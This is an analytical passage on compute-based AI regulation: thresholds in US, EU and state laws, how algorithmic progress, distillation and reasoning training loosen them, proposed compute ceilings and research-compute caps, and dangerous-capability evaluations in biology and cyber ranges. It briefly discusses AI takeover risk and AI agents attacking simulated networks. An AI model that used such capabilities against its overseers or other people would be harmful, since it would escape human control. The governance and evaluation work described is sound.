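*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating by compute. A developer must choose a model's size and data before an expensive training run, so it can estimate the compute in advance. A cloud company can check how heavily a customer used its chips without seeing the model or the data. Costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

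Chips are physical objects that a regulator can try to track, unlike ideas for better training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that reasons like this make compute uniquely suited to governance among the inputs to AI, but warns that some controls could concentrate power over an important technology.

Compute also avoids several problems with loss. It doesn't depend on the tokenizer or the choice of test data, and a developer can't change it by teaching a model to assign probability to nonsense. Compute satisfies the premise that somebody can measure the quantity, and does so better than any measure fisheries scientists have for fish.

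### What the laws say

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". California's SB 53 sets the same threshold, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute, and so does New York's RAISE Act, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The figure also appears in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives.

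The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for models or developers above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Tell the government about training plans, security and the results of safety tests |
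| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety information, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish safety information, report incidents within 72 hours |
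| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Not passed | Publish reports on new models, report incidents; audits for larger developers |

Each of these laws uses compute to decide who has to report, test or take precautions, and none forbids training a model because of its size. The EU also lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose a systemic risk.

Fisheries have thresholds of this kind too. For years the EU required fishing boats of 12 meters or more to carry satellite trackers. The rule only picked out boats worth watching, so regulators didn't have to derive the 12 meters from the state of a cod stock. The catch limit was a separate number, and the AI laws have no equivalent.

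American legislators have also begun to base the heavier duties on a developer's revenue. New York's original RAISE Act used compute to define the large developers that had extra obligations. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a 2026 amendment replaced that test with annual revenue above $500 million, as in California. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act no longer covers distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one.

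The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, combines the two tests. Every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a report on it. Developers that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million would need an annual audit. Those with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would have to give a licensed outside body continuing access to their records. The bill would also stop states from adding frontier safety rules. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on it since its referral to two House committees. Later that month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

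The bill does contain something close to a coercive limit. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development of a frontier model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The order would rest on a judgment of danger, and compute would matter only because the bill defines a "frontier model" as one above 10^26.

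That definition could exclude many models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Under the bill's definition, the Secretary could not suspend work on any of those models, however dangerous they turned out to be. McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply there argues that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10^26 FLOP, which is consistent with his saying "most".

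### What the count leaves out

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it in 2024, and regulators would otherwise have to recount every time somebody adjusted a model. The American state laws and the FRONTIER Act also count later training, as do the recitals (explanatory notes) at the start of the EU's AI Act.

The legislators seem to have been right about this. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. But Epoch AI also thinks that adding the two together is misleading, because an operation used for reasoning training can improve a model's ability much more than one used for pretraining. It compares GPT-4o with o1, which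 is probably the same model with additional training to reason. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of hard science questions and o1 scored 77%, though the additional training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and spends another tenth of that on reasoning, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25. The model would fall below the 10^26 threshold, even though it might be far more capable than a covered model that used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP on pretraining alone.

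Distillation leaves a larger gap because the small model learns from the outputs of a large one, and so benefits from compute counted in somebody else's total or in an earlier one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. The reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning also use compute that the laws usually leave out.

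Developers and users can also use compute after training. A model that thinks for longer, or makes many attempts at a problem, may match one with a much larger training run. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers adding this compute to the threshold, but that would make the rule depend on how people use a model as well as on how a company built it. The effect has limits. GPT-4, for example, probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual compute.

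Heim and Koessler admit that there is no standard way to count training compute, but don't think the details matter much when the largest runs are growing fourfold every year. That is reasonable if crossing the threshold only triggers a duty to report. The details would matter more if a company had to abandon a run because it reached 1.01 × 10^26 operations.

### Compute as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, then head of research at the nonprofit arm of the AI company Cohere, calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Better data and training methods let small models beat much larger ones, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. The known harms of language models, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, already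 occur far below either legal threshold. Hooker also thinks that vague rules for counting FLOP would leave loopholes.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because compute is loosely related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. But they would use it only to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, and would then base the precautions required of the developer on tests of those models. They think Hooker misses this distinction and criticizes the laws for something the laws don't do.

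Under the laws as they stood in 2024, Heim and Koessler have the stronger argument. A badly placed filter does limited harm. Developers of some harmless models have to file paperwork if it is too low, and regulators miss a model they might have wanted to see if it is too high, though other laws still apply to that model. A duty to report is also mild, which fits Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude measure should trigger only mild duties.

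The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected, in remarks quoted by ABC News, that 10^26 might be "the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer". The 2023 order would have required a company training such a model to tell the government about the training run and its safety tests. His objection would be much more serious against a law that forbade the run.

But even a threshold used only as a filter has to catch the right models. If most of Anthropic's 2026 releases fell below 10^26, the American threshold may now miss models that its drafters would have wanted to see, and Hooker's warning about relying on a fixed number seems stronger than it did in 2024.

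Hooker suggests a threshold that moves automatically, set at some percentile of the models released each year, along with an index that combines several measures of risk. The moving threshold would keep attention on the leading models, but it would not show whether they were dangerous, because some models would exceed it every year regardless of their risk.

### Whether anyone derived 10^26 from harm

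A reference point needs a reason for its value, but Hooker found that none of the policies using 10^25 or 10^26 explained why they chose that number over a larger or smaller one. Both are round powers of ten, and both make most sense in relation to the models of the time. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler counted one model officially reported above 10^25 and a few more, including GPT-4, that outsiders estimated to be above it. They knew of none officially reported above 10^26. The EU had therefore set its threshold low enough to cover the leading models, and the United States had set its threshold just above them. Heim and Koessler were even less sure that the separate US threshold for biology made sense.

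The scaling law offers no better reason for choosing 10^26. Under the original Chinchilla constants, a model trained on about 17 tokens per parameter has a loss of 1.85 at 10^25 FLOP, 1.81 at 10^26 and 1.77 at 10^27. The curve flattens without a peak like the one that suggests a limit in Schaefer's curve.

The nearest thing to a derivation came from Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53. In 2024 he was defending SB 1047, an earlier bill with the same figure that the governor later vetoed. In a letter quoted by ABC News, he argued that existing models had been tested for highly hazardous capabilities, and that a threshold of 10^26 would exclude many models known to be incapable of causing critical harm.

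This resembles a method that fisheries scientists use when they can't estimate the size at which a stock would collapse. They take the smallest size from which the stock has recovered and treat anything lower as unsafe. A limit set this way is based on the extremes of past experience, and it is defensible as long as somebody revises it when that experience changes.

In AI, the relationship between compute and capability has changed. Wiener's evidence came from 2024 models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 uses better methods and gets more post-training, so tests of the older models can't show that it is safe. Wiener treated the figure as provisional, and so did the executive order, which told the Commerce Department to update the order's technical conditions regularly.

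Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made a more modest defense in the same article. He called the count of operations "sort of the best thing we have" for identifying models that might be dangerous. That was probably true in 2024, but it doesn't establish that any particular count is safe.

Of all these texts, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring a real reference point. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It directs a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set the threshold at the level that best separates models posing such a risk from those that don't. Nobody has a formula for estimating deaths from FLOP, so the official would have to develop the science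 needed to set that threshold.

The bill also lets the official raise the threshold but not lower it. This is odd, because the bill directs the official to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. There are also reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler mention that models above a threshold may prove harmless, and that cheaper chips bring smaller companies within its scope. But if dangerous models turned up at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the official would need a new act of Congress to cover them. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold without new legislation.

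### Proposals for a ceiling

Some people do want compute to be a coercive limit. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, drafted an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The same year, Aguirre proposed limiting training runs to 10^27 FLOP and the speed of running a model to 10^20 operations a second. The speed limit partly addresses compute used after training.

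MIRI's and Aguirre's ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand. By comparison, Schaefer's and Fox's models give values for B_MSY that differ by about a quarter, and fisheries scientists consider that a problem. MIRI's ceiling would have ruled out PaLM, which Google trained in 2022 with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre's is ten times the American reporting threshold. The gap between the ceilings mostly reflects different views of how much existing AI the world can tolerate and how wide the safety margin should be, and measuring compute can't settle either question.

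The lower ceiling would also be harder to enforce. A thousand H100s could reach 10^24 in about a month for roughly $1.4 million, at Clark's price of $2 per chip-hour, so inspectors would have to watch very many buyers. Reaching 10^27 in the same time would take a million H100s, which are much harder to hide.

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, instead proposes a cap on the total compute that all high-stakes training runs could use in a given period. A regulator would set the cap and sell permits that developers could trade. Independent evaluators would assign each developer a risk multiplier. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, a company with a multiplier of 0.5 would need permits for 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while one with a multiplier of 2 would need permits for 2 × 10^26. Companies would therefore have a financial reason to improve their safeguards.

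This incentive is attractive, but it loosens the cap. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, together they could use twice the nominal total. Because the permits are tradable, one company could also buy most of them and carry out a single enormous run, which may be the most dangerous use of the compute. The scheme would need a separate limit on individual runs. Christoph also concedes that "compute is not harm" and that companies might split their work into pieces to stay below the thresholds. The risk multiplier would have to reflect how dangerous the models are, and somebody would have to work it out by testing them.

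Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would restrict what companies do with their chips. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing used to make models more capable from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. Unlike a ceiling on single runs, a rule like this could slow research as well as large training runs. It depends on classifying every workload correctly, and Dean and Larsen argue that basic record-keeping wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat. They think the error could be about 6% with stronger audits.

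### Limiting effort instead of catch

All these ceilings restrict what goes into AI development, as some fishery rules restrict what goes into fishing. Regulators can limit the number of boats or the days each one spends at sea, without limiting how much the crews catch. New England's groundfish fishery, which includes cod and haddock, relied largely on limiting days at sea from 1994 until 2010, when most of the fleet moved to catch limits. A group of Pacific island states runs a market in fishing days for tuna boats, which is somewhat like Christoph's permits.

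Effort limits have an advantage over quotas. Fishing mortality is catchability times effort, F = qE, so if the number of fishing days is fixed, the catch falls when the stock does, even if no one has noticed the decline. Regulators don't need a new biomass estimate every year, and an overestimate like the one that contributed to the collapse of northern cod does less harm.

A compute ceiling has the first half of this advantage, because officials could enforce it without estimating how dangerous each model was, but it lacks the automatic correction. The same fishing effort catches fewer fish when a stock is in trouble, but nothing similarly reduces what the same compute produces when AI becomes more dangerous than expected.

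The weakness of effort limits is that q changes. Owners who may fish for only 100 days a year buy bigger engines, larger nets and better sonar, so each day catches more. Take the stock from the earlier example, with r = 0.4 and an unfished size of a million tonnes. Regulators set the number of days so that qE = 0.2, and the stock should settle at 500,000 tonnes. If q rises by 3% a year, then after ten years the same number of days gives an F of about 0.27. The stock would now settle at

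K × (1 − F/r) = 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.27/0.4) ≈ 330,000 tonnes

although no boat has broken the rule.

Counting FLOP avoids part of this problem, because an operation is the same on any chip. A limit in chip-hours would loosen whenever companies bought faster chips, as a limit on fishing days does when boats get bigger engines, so Dean and Larsen's scheme has to weight each type of chip. But a limit in FLOP doesn't restrict methods that get more ability out of each operation, and it gives companies another reason to look for them. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* makes this objection even to thresholds that only trigger reporting. Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency gains are natural progress and not a way of evading the rule. That is fair to the companies, but it doesn't change what a model under the ceiling can do.

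A fishery regulator can detect a rise in catchability by comparing the fleet's catches with a research survey, then cut the number of fishing days. At 3% a year, catchability takes about 23 years to double, and only then would the fleet in the example catch fish faster than even a small stock could replace them. AI developers improve their methods much faster than that, so an AI regulator would often need a new, separate measure of what models could do at a given amount of compute.

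## How algorithmic progress weakens compute thresholds

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, for example, found a better balance of model size and training text that could reach the same loss with a half to a quarter of the compute. The same number of FLOP then produced a more capable model, even though chips were no faster.

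Algorithmic progress is a problem for the fourth premise, that a measure stays informative once it becomes a limit. Computing operations are hard to fake, so the count should stay accurate. But developers would keep improving their methods under any compute law, and the faster they improve them, the sooner a threshold loses its original meaning.

### Estimating the rate

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Researchers estimate it as the part of AI's improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, much as economists estimate productivity growth. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using published results on standard collections of text. They took a version of the Chinchilla formula and replaced each model's size, N, and amount of data, D, with "effective" values that grow every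 year:

N_eff = N × e^(a × years)

D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

The fitted values of a and b are those that best explain why newer models predict text better than older ones of the same size. On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

The estimate is now mostly of historical interest. It covers only pretraining through 2023, so it leaves out the gains developers have since made by teaching models to reason.

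Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of loss. They combined 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models into a single scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and related it to compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability a model gains from more compute when its methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The team estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share their data and methods and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute, so the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

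The range around that figure runs from 1 to 50, and a value of 1 would mean no progress. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from only twelve models, all from one company. The Llama 2 family gives a 4-fold fall per year and Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold fall, and the team doesn't know why they differ so much. Following the models with the best methods, instead of those with the highest capability, raises the central estimate to a 9-fold fall per year.

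Frontier models as a whole gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale. If 0.3 of that came from better methods, a little over half of the progress would have happened even with a ceiling on training compute. Ivanov found a very similar share for a ceiling on pretraining loss.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

Both estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. This seems to be wrong for the improvements that mattered most. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 implied by the 2024 estimate. They removed innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain in total, and adding others from the literature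 brought this to less than 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain came from two changes that help more in larger runs. The bigger one was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, this reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 8 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives a factor of 352. The other change was the switch from an earlier scaling law, which Kaplan helped write, to Chinchilla's balance of model size and training data. Including smaller improvements, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a total gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year.

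These are long extrapolations. The largest transformer they trained had 29 million parameters, while Chinchilla had 70 billion, so a small error in the slope would become a large one at that scale. The rate also depends heavily on the baseline. A modern design that uses only part of the model on each token seems to gain 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold.

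If gains from new methods do depend on scale, a compute limit would work better. Small developers and hidden projects would benefit less from new methods than frontier companies would, so dangerous capabilities would spread to smaller training runs more slowly than the sixfold figure implies. The limit would also make better methods harder to find, because researchers can't easily notice an improvement that only appears in runs larger than the limit allows.

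But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because companies were building ever larger ones. Under a compute ceiling, the same researchers would look for methods that work below it, and nobody knows how many exist.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also thinks the effect is smaller than it looks. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A comparison across ten years of growing budgets would attribute much of the effect of scale to better methods, while a comparison with last quarter's methods would attribute very little of it. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their own progress the second way. If so, the fast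 rates they see internally would mostly continue if compute were frozen.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

Take a capability that needs a training run of 10^26 FLOP today. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, it will need

10^26 ÷ 6 = 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year

10^26 ÷ 6^3 = 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP after three years

The second figure is less than DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. At Clark's price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, the run would cost around $320,000. The table repeats the calculation with the other estimates.

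| Estimate | Yearly fall | Halving time | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 11 months | 4.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.8 times | 8 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 4.6 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), best methods | 9 times | 3.8 months | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

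The third-year figures are the least reliable, partly because they apply savings from large runs to much smaller ones. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a fixed threshold becomes about nine times looser in three years.

Limits on fishing effort weaken in the same way, but far more slowly. Maria Palomares and Daniel Pauly collected published estimates of how fast boats' fishing power rises and put the rate at a few percent a year. At 2% a year, fishing power doubles in 35 years, and at 4% in about 18. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability halves in less than five months. In the earlier fishery example, ten years of better gear raised fishing mortality from 0.20 to about 0.27 with no increase in fishing days. Algorithmic progress would loosen a compute threshold by the same proportion in about two months.

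A fishery regulator can offset a 3% annual rise in fishing efficiency by cutting fishing days by about 3% every year, which is unpopular but possible. To offset algorithmic progress, a compute regulator would have to lower the threshold by 83% every year.

### Frontier models below 10^26

In a December post answering Pachocki, Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took "considerably less" (quoted by backslashN). Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities.

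One of those estimates came from Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN's post. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but now thinks they used roughly half as many chips as first assumed, doing higher-precision arithmetic at about half the speed. Those corrections cut the estimate by a factor of about four, which puts it below the American threshold. Anthropic had already corrected the business professor Ethan Mollick in 2025, just after he published an article on new AI models. It told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger. Simon Willison's blog quotes the correction.

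The disclosure matters less for legal duties that apply to a whole company than for those that apply to individual models, because a company that has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations would still count as a frontier developer.

President Biden's executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. A capability that would have needed that much compute then would need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP now at the sixfold rate, or about 10^25 at the rate estimated by Gundlach and colleagues. So even at the slower rate, a legislature would have to set the threshold at about 10^25 FLOP, the European figure, to cover the same capabilities today.

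The disclosure may also mean that the sixfold rate is too low. The method attributes any improvement that compute doesn't explain to better algorithms, so if outsiders overestimate a recent model's compute, they underestimate its algorithmic progress. This is only a possibility, because Kaplan's remark concerns models released after the data in the Rosetta Stone paper ends, but it is a reason not to count on the lower end of the range.

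backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion about international agreements. One proposal, known as Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public and rely on monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, a cluster too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough, or might be already. Another commenter adds that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's authors assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

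Nesov replies that everything depends on where the more dangerous capabilities begin. If Claude Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and methods introduced since its pretraining cut the compute required by a factor of three, an equally capable model would still need 10^26 today. That is somewhat reassuring, but on those numbers a model that was well above the American threshold when Anthropic trained it could now be reproduced right at the threshold.

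### Distillation, reinforcement learning and run-time compute

The efficiency estimates mostly describe developers who train a model from scratch. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate, so a developer who can train a model on a stronger model's outputs can get below a threshold faster than the table suggests. Nesov guesses that Anthropic may have done something like this in 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8 learning partly from the larger Claude Mythos 5.

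Reinforcement learning has had a similar effect. Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute.

Reasoning models offset part of this gain because they use more compute each time someone runs them. The higher running costs constrain a company with a billion users but would matter much less to an attacker who needs good answers to a few hundred questions.

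### Thresholds that move

To offset algorithmic progress, legislators could make the threshold fall on a schedule, for instance by a factor of six every January. But they would have to choose the rate in advance, and they could easily get it wrong. If they chose six and the true rate was 2.1, the threshold after three years would be 23 times lower than it should be. If the true rate was nine, it would be more than three times too high.

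A falling threshold would also soon cover small developers, though sparing them was one of the main attractions of using compute. After three years of falling at the sixfold rate, it would cover a training run that many university departments could afford. It would also cover Chinchilla, which is harmless by current standards, because a threshold that low only makes sense for models built with the newest methods. Regulators would have to exempt models built with older methods or accept a lot of pointless paperwork.

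Even a single reduction in the threshold has met resistance. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the former White House adviser David Sacks objected in November to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, saying it would burden smaller developers and favor the richest laboratories. He said the proposed figure was about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models. Kaplan's disclosure four days later suggests that Sacks overstated the gap, at least for most of Anthropic's models. The concern about small developers doesn't depend on the size of that gap, though, and would grow with every further cut to the threshold.

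Other proposals would set the threshold relative to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. This avoids forecasting and limits the paperwork to a few companies. But the largest runs have grown about fourfold a year, so the threshold would rise while the compute needed for any given capability fell. If the threshold rose fourfold in a year and the compute needed fell sixfold, a model exactly at today's threshold could be matched by one using a twenty-fourth of the new threshold.

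Such a rule would suit a government that mainly wants to watch the leaders, since new dangers will probably appear there first, and it would give that government a limited time to prepare before others catch up. If methods spread freely and efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 15 months behind, compared with about three years if efficiency improves 2.1 times a year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that secret methods could lengthen the delay, because the leaders' gains would no longer help everyone else. Smaller developers would still catch up eventually, unless shared progress stopped.

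A relative threshold also requires regulators to know how much compute the leading companies use. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that outsiders don't know this, so companies would have to report it confidentially. Some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 weren't especially large, so a rule based on the largest training run could miss some of the most capable models.

### Limiting research compute instead

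All of these thresholds apply to single training runs, which have become a small part of AI companies' computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI. At Clark's price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost around 1% of that. Much of the rest pays for serving customers and for the experiments that produce better methods.

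It may be better to limit those experiments instead. Kaplan reports that algorithms have driven most of the recent gains, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* explains how both can be true. It estimates that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60 to 80% of overall AI progress, but that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall progress by only 15 to 20%, partly because new ideas still need compute for testing.

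Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for this relationship:

rate of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share is less than half once you account for the extra compute a company would buy to keep its faster researchers supplied. The exponents in this calculation are rough guesses, but the more of the acceleration comes from compute, the more a limit on research compute could slow it.

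The most developed plan for such a limit is Dean and Larsen's. If a company cut the share of its compute spent on improving capabilities from 66% to 20%, as in their example, and kept the same number of researchers, Tadepalli's formula gives

(20/66)^0.45 = 0.58

so software progress would continue at 58% of its former speed. It would probably slow down more than that, because AI agents now do much of the research labor and also run on the company's chips. Dean and Larsen count those agents against the cap. If agents did all the work, both inputs would shrink and progress would fall to about 30% of its former speed.

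A cap on the share of compute used for research still lets the amount grow. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, research compute would return to its old level about ten months after the cut, though it would still be far below what it would have been without the cap. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by one year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to negotiate something more durable.

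Enforcing the cap would take much more than counting FLOP. Companies would log every workload with its owner, chips, code and data, then classify it as capabilities work or something else. Perhaps every two weeks, they would publish the totals and describe around 30 randomly chosen projects they had classed as harmless. An outside auditor would check the disclosures. Even serving customers would need checking, because a company can train its next model on their conversations.

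Dean and Larsen worry most about companies moving work onto somebody else's computers and doing capabilities research under another name. Either could happen without anyone lying outright. If the 6% error they expect from a stronger audit means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using its 15% allowance might really be using 21%, or 1.4 times as much. Under Tadepalli's formula, the extra compute would make progress about 16% faster than intended, which seems tolerable for a limit meant to slow research. Nobody has yet tested the 6% figure on a real company.

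A compute cap would also miss research that uses little compute. Westover and Sheffield treat such activities as negligible, so a brilliant idea tested on a few chips would hardly count. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues make this less worrying, because they found that the biggest past improvements showed most of their value only at scale. The omission would matter more if researchers under a cap turned to methods that work in small runs.

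The cap would also leave out much of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Capping these companies would slow the research most likely to advance the frontier, but the methods they had already found would keep spreading to everyone else. Regulators would still have to find out what models built with those methods could do.

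## Dangerous-capability evaluations as the basis for a limit

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. Most cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI that speeds up AI research. Evaluators test the trained model itself, so their results reflect capabilities gained from reinforcement learning, distillation and better methods, which a count of FLOP can miss.

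The approach that takes the least work is to run a new model on standard benchmarks and compare it with an older model that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores lower, the developer can usually stop testing, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. This comparison doesn't help with a model that outscores all its predecessors, and a limit would mainly be for such models. For those, the developer has to test whether the model removes a particular obstacle to causing harm, or simulate a large part of an attack from beginning to end.

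### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. The 153 participants, who had little lab experience, were given eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Nobody taught the participants laboratory methods or told them which materials they needed.

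Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models did seem to help people get further. The AI group was ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. But the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

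The trial was too small to show that the models were harmless. With only nine successes in total, the 95% range for the effect runs from cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate. The results also appeared six months after the laboratory work ended, and developers had released stronger models by then.

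Running the test on a computer makes it cheaper. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used 10 participants without a scientific background for questions and written tasks, and 47 participants with a scientific background for coding tasks. This design leaves out the practical skills that Hong and colleagues set out to include, such as handling cells without contaminating them.

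### Cyber ranges and exploit tasks

Hacking tests are quicker, because evaluators can repeat them and a computer can check the result. In a cyber range, an AI agent has to break into a simulated network by finding and carrying out a chain of attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has two of these ranges. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of them, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

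Ten attempts are too few to learn much about the models that failed, because a model with a true success rate of 25% would fail all ten about 6% of the time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the improvement on multi-step attacks significant. But Quinn, a journalist who covered the results, reported that AISI couldn't determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

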